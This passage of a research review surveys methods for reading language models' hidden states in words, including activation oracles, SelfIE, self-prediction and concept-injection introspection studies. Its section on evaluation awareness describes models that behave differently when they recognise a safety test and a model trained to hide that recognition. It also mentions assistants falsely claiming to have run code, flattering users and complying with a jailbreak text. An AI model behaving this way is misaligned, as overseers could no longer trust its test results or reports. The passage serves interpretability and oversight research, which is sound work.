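Another of the three tasks is a poorer test of premise 5. The target model receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and follows it without revealing it. Anyone with the prompt could decode this instruction, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

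### One text and several models

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to rule out text inversion. The experimenters gave the same text to three models that had learned to hint at different words, then read their hidden states with a verbaliser trained on the original model. The descriptions named different words for different models. A verbaliser that only reconstructed the input would have described all three in the same way, and one that relied on its own knowledge would have had no reason to connect each model with its own word.

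*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* rules out reconstruction of the input in another way. The experimenters combined states from the words of an analogy into one vector that should represent the missing word. For "man is to king as woman is to", for example, that word would be "queen". The combined vector had no source text to reconstruct. The descriptions might still have reached the missing word by association with one of the supplied words, so the experimenters looked at analogies for which the third word's state alone never led to it. For these analogies, the combined vector still led to the missing word in 77% to 82% of descriptions at the most informative position. A verbaliser can therefore describe a direction in the space of states, not just recover a text. However, the experimenters computed the vector themselves, so the result is little evidence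 of what a model represents on its own.

Such comparisons are the best evidence for premise 5, but nearly all of them involve narrow fine-tuning, which can leave traces in a model's states that are unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by making ordinary chat 90% of the training data for their secret-word models, but they caution that real training changes a model in more ways than their experiments do. A secret word also stays the same every time, while a model's interpretation changes from passage to passage.

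Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case closer to interpretation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, although the only obvious hint in the message was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers also counted mentions of languages in descriptions from five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

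Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to expect Russian, so the descriptions seem to have revealed how the model was interpreting its user. The researchers later found faulty training examples that fitted this explanation: the prompts had been translated into English, but the replies had been left in the original language. The five transcripts were chosen because the model had switched languages, so they don't show how often such descriptions would raise a false alarm. But they do show the kind of mismatch between text and interpretation that the pot and the key would provide in Marta's story.

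### Changing the model according to its description

A description might be true of the model and still refer to something that has no effect on its output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the model in the way the description suggests and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

Chen and colleagues did this by editing weights in their experiment on humans and aliens. If $f_\theta$ is the layer they edited, *h* its input and *v* the state whose description was about equality, the training reduces

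$$\left(v - f_\theta(h)_i\right)^2$$

by adjusting the layer's weights θ. Nearly all the answers then favoured equality, which hardly ever happened with randomly chosen states, so the description of *v* matched the effect of installing *v*. This is evidence about the new state. It doesn't show that the model had been weighing humans against aliens in the old one, and because the edit changes a layer permanently, it can affect how the model processes any other text.

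A second experiment used descriptions as a training signal. Chen and colleagues took the model's states at layer 15 while it read a question about making a petrol bomb. The model itself judged whether each description mentioned harmful objects, and this gave a reward *R* of −1 if it did and +1 if it didn't. The loss was

$$-R\,\frac{h^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}(h)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h) \rVert^2}$$

where sg means that the training treats that copy of *h* as a constant. Reducing this loss shortens the states with harmful descriptions and lengthens the others. After eight updates, a text designed to make the model comply with harmful requests succeeded in 4.4% of 388 cases, down from 89.06%. The model still answered 95.85% of a set of known facts correctly.

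This suggests that the descriptions identified states involved in giving harmful answers. But Chen and colleagues report a random comparison only for the experiment on equality, and almost any training that weakens a model's response to a harmful question might make it refuse more. The question also made the harmful subject obvious, so a reader with only the text could have made the same judgement. The experiment therefore tests whether the states matter, not whether their descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

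Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the states directly. Their edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time, added a vector to the original state and left the rest of the state in place. They also tried a more demanding test, in which the vector rebuilt from the edited description replaces the state altogether:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{R(z_{\text{edited}})}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}}) \rVert}$$

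Here *R* is the reconstructor. On Opus 4.6, this had no effect on the rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. In Opus, the plan may have mattered more at another layer or been spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

A successful edit also doesn't show that every sentence of the description is true. The description of the rabbit state quoted several lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, and the researchers changed the animal in those lines along with everything else. The experiment on false starting summaries in the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that the reconstructor can make good use of false statements. An edit can therefore steer a model through words that misdescribe its input, as long as the reconstructor has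 learned to use them.

To change "reward" to "penalty", the researchers averaged the effect of five edited descriptions and added the result at the one system prompt token where the model seemed to represent the reward most strongly. The model answered with a number in all ten repetitions, so the edit hadn't simply confused it. But the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, so anyone who read it could have described that reward.

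The secret word and the edited reward thus support different parts of premise 5. The secret word shows that a description can contain information that is not in the input, though the model may not have been using the word at that moment. With the edited reward, the description can be matched to something the model uses, though that information was also in the input. The strongest evidence would combine a description that no text-only reader could have written with an edit that changes the model's behaviour as predicted. The planned rhyme comes close, since the prompt doesn't mention a rabbit, but a reader who sees "carrot" and "grab it" can also guess the next rhyme.

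### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

Models sometimes behave differently because they recognise a safety test, which makes the result less informative. Descriptions of hidden states could reveal this recognition when the model doesn't mention it, but nobody can independently check what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. They described 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of responses counted as aware.

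The measure generally fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. It would also fall if the verbaliser described only the text, because the rewritten questions look less like tests to any reader. Adding or subtracting a vector associated with being tested also moved the measure as expected, without changing the prompt. But the verbaliser may have been describing the added vector rather than a belief that the vector produced.

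In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a stand-in for the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning. They then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from earlier states. They scored each method by how often it ranked a response with the sign above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Activation oracles reached a median of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. With its training switched off, the oracle scored 0.362 on the same question, but the best of 18 ways of reading the untrained model reached 0.580. Probes reached 0.661, and a method that converts states into vocabulary scores reached 0.717. Donnelly and colleagues consider none of these methods reliable.

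The section sign is an imperfect label. When the prompt didn't specify whether it was an evaluation, the model used the sign mostly for questions in an exam format and seldom for requests that seemed designed to test its ethics. That should have made the task easier, since that format is visible in the text.

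## Whether the reader must be the same model

Most of the verbalisers described so far began as copies of the target model, and the name SelfIE refers to self-interpretation. A copy might describe a hidden state well because it has special knowledge of itself, or because its weights suit the state's format. SelfIE needs only a reader that can use the state, so suitable weights would be enough, without any special self-knowledge.

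### Three arrangements

There are three ways to get a report on how a model represents Marta's passage. A researcher can question the model during the run in which it reads the passage. They can also record a hidden state from that run and have a copy of the model describe it, or they can have a different model describe the recorded state.

SelfIE inserts the hidden state into a copy of the target model. Because the copy has the same weights, its layers respond to each direction in the vector much as the target's own layers would. But the copy didn't produce the state, since it hasn't processed the passage, and nothing in its run marks the vector as its own. If the experimenter inserted a state from a fine-tuned version of the model instead, the copy would describe it by the same process, as verbalisers did in the secret-word games.

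A model that answers in the same run can attend to its states for the whole passage, whereas the copy in SelfIE receives only one of them. A copy could recover all of them by reading the passage again, since the same weights compute the same states from the same text.

### When a different model reads the state

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that descriptions are more expressive when Vicuna 13B replaces Vicuna 7B as the reader. Both models belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence about readers in general.

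*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* describes a test across model families. The states came from Llama-3.1-8B, and the reader was either another Llama or Mistral's Ministral-8B. For the trained method, the experimenters trained Ministral directly on Llama's states. For Patchscopes, they fitted an affine map from one model's states to the other's.

| Fact to recover | Trained, Llama reads | Trained, Ministral reads | Patchscopes, Llama reads | Patchscopes, Ministral reads |
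|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 8% | 4% | 8% |

The trained method's average fell from 64% to 8%. Llama's trained figures seem to be averages over 15 source layers, whereas Ministral read only layer 15. But at that layer alone, Llama still scored 78% on currencies. The Patchscopes average started much lower and fell from 12% to 8%.

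Ministral apparently couldn't tell from the vectors which country the text was about. It had the knowledge to answer, because it named the right currency 85% of the time when given the source text in words, and the questions didn't require any knowledge of Llama in particular.

A difference in format could produce such a result even if no model knew anything about itself. Suppose that for any passage the reader's own state is the target's state *h* after a rotation *Q*. The two sets of states contain the same information, and the distances between them are the same:

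$$\lVert Qh_1 - Qh_2 \rVert = \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

The reader's weights *W* were trained to work on the rotated vector *Qh*. If an experimenter inserts *h* unchanged, the next step computes *Wh* instead of *WQh*, and the result may be meaningless. A copy of the target model could read *h* directly, but it would lose this advantage if the experimenter first multiplied *h* by *Q* for the other reader. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the example suggests aligning the formats and testing how much of the copy's advantage remains.

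### The advantage of a copy

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe the internal directions of Llama-3.1-8B, using SAE directions with known labels and inserting each vector in place of a token's embedding. Reader models whose vectors were a different size from Llama's also needed a linear map.

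They tested the readers on 1,550 SAE directions held out from training, on ordinary hidden states, and on differences between the states of two similar texts. For SAE directions, a language model compared the descriptions with the known labels. For the other two, a second model used each description to predict where the vector would be active in a set of texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores are out of 100.

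| Reader | SAE directions | Hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

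The target model was no better at reading its own hidden states than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, a different model with similar internal states. Both read them far better than Qwen3-8B or the 70B Llama, although the 70B model is nearly nine times as large. Resemblance to the target therefore mattered more than being the same model or having greater general ability. Li and colleagues also found that readers scored higher the more similar their states were to the target's.

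The two rows for the 70B model test alignment directly. In one version, the map started with random numbers and was trained along with the reader. In the other, Li and colleagues first adjusted the map to turn the 8B model's states into the 70B model's states for the same text. On SAE directions, this closed about 84% of the gap to a copy of the target trained by the same method. It closed about 56% of the gap on hidden states and 39% on differences.

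Much of the copy's advantage therefore came from the states already being in its format. The rest could have too, because a linear map can't convert one model's states exactly into another's. The maps that started with random numbers had been trained only on SAE directions, which put them at a further disadvantage when tested on full hidden states. Li and colleagues call the copy's advantage "privileged access", but a reader could get these results without identifying the states as its own.

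The untrained copy provides some support for SelfIE. It described hidden states better than the trained readers from Qwen and the 70B Llama, and came within seven points of the trained copy. Its scores are an upper bound, though, because Li and colleagues tried five lengths for each vector and counted only the best description.

### Predicting what a copy would do

In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the reader received no hidden states. The target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The reader had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was completely right 83.4% of the time and a trained Llama 58.1%. Qwen without this training was completely right 8.9% of the time and seldom predicted any change.

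The format of a vector can't explain this gap, because the reader worked from text alone. But a copy's answers resemble the target's, so it can succeed without inspecting anything, by working out how it would answer the question itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same possibility about earlier experiments, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to use this kind of advantage. The experimenters gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which reads a conversation and answers questions about the assistant in it. In training, the observer predicted facts about the assistant's replies before seeing them. It also had to explain replies that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate.

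The tests used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user or claimed to have run code it never ran. The scores measure how well each method ranked true cases above false ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant answering for itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
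| External model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer beat the activation oracle by a clear margin, but it could read the whole conversation and compute its own states at every layer, while the oracle had only the hidden states it was given. The two were also trained on different data. For both reasons, we can't tell from this comparison whether self-report is a better way to extract the same information.

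The two other models had the observer's training data but not its weights, and the experimenters take their low scores as evidence of privileged access. But an external model without that training scored 0.828, so something besides the missing weights probably lowered their scores. The observer's advantage over the external model is only 0.08, and it disappeared when both reasoned at length before stating a probability (0.823 for the observer and 0.822 for the external model).

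The observer's weights also differ slightly from those of the assistant that produced the conversations, so its states are close but not identical to the assistant's. The experimenters acknowledge that the observer may simply have learned to model the assistant's behaviour. They didn't test whether its free-form answers were accurate, though such answers would be closer to summaries of a hidden state.

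### Reporting a state in the same run

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reports of a model's present state by changing the state while the model was answering. To find a vector for a word such as "dust", he took the state just before the reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector *v* to the states of one layer, at some strength α, from just before the question to the end of the reply:

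$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way up the model. None of the Claude models in public use claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often did, as did models trained only to continue text. None of the models trained only to continue text had more hits than false alarms.

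Lindsey checked whether the injected vector simply makes "yes" more likely by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't answer yes more often. Opus 4.1 also still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it didn't have to claim detection in order to talk about dust.

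The most interesting part of the result is the model's claim to have detected an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that the model can't produce this claim just by turning the vector into words, because a vector for dust has no direct connection to the idea of being injected. But the model does need to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

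In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The percentages exclude incoherent replies and are the lowest and highest results across layers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
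| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", regardless of the injected concept. The right word also came up much less often when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is. They think the right word appears only because continuing the injection during the reply makes the model more likely to say it.

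SelfIE prompts a model to put a vector's content into words, but not to report whether it has noticed anything. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the naming part of Lindsey's result doesn't require introspection and comes from the same process by which a copy of the model describes a vector in SelfIE.

The evidence for detection is also weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that at the same setting, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real.

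Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, present evidence that a model can also recognise the content. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32B Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. By default the model reported 0.3% of the injections, but this rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's choice among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of the 3.17 that perfect identification would give. Lederman and Mahowald object that this result doesn't distinguish recognising a concept from being more likely to say its name.

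### Which representations a model can report

A model may represent something clearly and still be unable to report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in a hidden state affects the final-layer states at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

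$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying by the output matrix *P* gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A state that lies along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to output "rugby" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues then took concept vectors like Lindsey's and split each into a combination of up to 16 such directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

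For example, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and tried to change its choice before it answered. When they exchanged only the small part of the vectors, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 5% when they exchanged only the remainder at the same strength, and it fell to zero when they also prevented later layers from converting the remainder into the reportable directions.

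Part of this result follows from the method, since Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, but the size of the difference is still informative. An untrained copy has to turn a concept vector into words the way the model ordinarily does, so most of the vector may have little influence on the description. SelfIE does let the early layers process the vector again, so they have another opportunity to convert it, and a trained verbaliser may learn to use more of it.

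The question also affects what becomes reportable. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose suitable words, but the direction for "past" never became prominent. That direction did become prominent when a question before the passage asked when the events took place. SelfIE's source prompts usually contain no such question. The TextWorld prompt did tell the model to expect a question, which may have put the right answer into a form that the copy could report.

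### What counts as introspection

Lindsey defines introspection functionally. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it has a certain thought, not just have an urge to say the word. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition. On this reading, the favourable evidence is that the model detects injections before naming them and almost never reports one when there is none. Lederman and Mahowald count detection as a form of introspection even when the model can't identify what was injected. They compare it to an account of human introspection in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

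*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a stricter standard. The report must rest on information absent from the input, and it must come from a representation about the model's other representations. The paper first examines experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A classifier using only the initial word embeddings did as well as the models or better, so the input was enough to predict the labels. When the experimenters shuffled the labels used to define a direction in the states, so that the direction no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

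Concept injection avoids that problem, but a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting any unusual state. The experimenters therefore added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. These errors would also count against the models' accuracy as Lindsey defines it, but the experimenters couldn't test the Claude model he had used.

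Better accuracy wouldn't settle the stricter question, because a simple rule could detect many injections without representing anything about the model's thoughts. It would only have to print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length passed a threshold. *Can LLMs Introspect?* therefore calls for evidence of how a model produces its answers, as well as the answers themselves.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see good evidence that some information is available throughout the model for reasoning and report, but only preliminary signs that the model monitors itself. They also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. Anthropic invited the commentary, and Dehaene and Naccache helped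 develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study it discusses.
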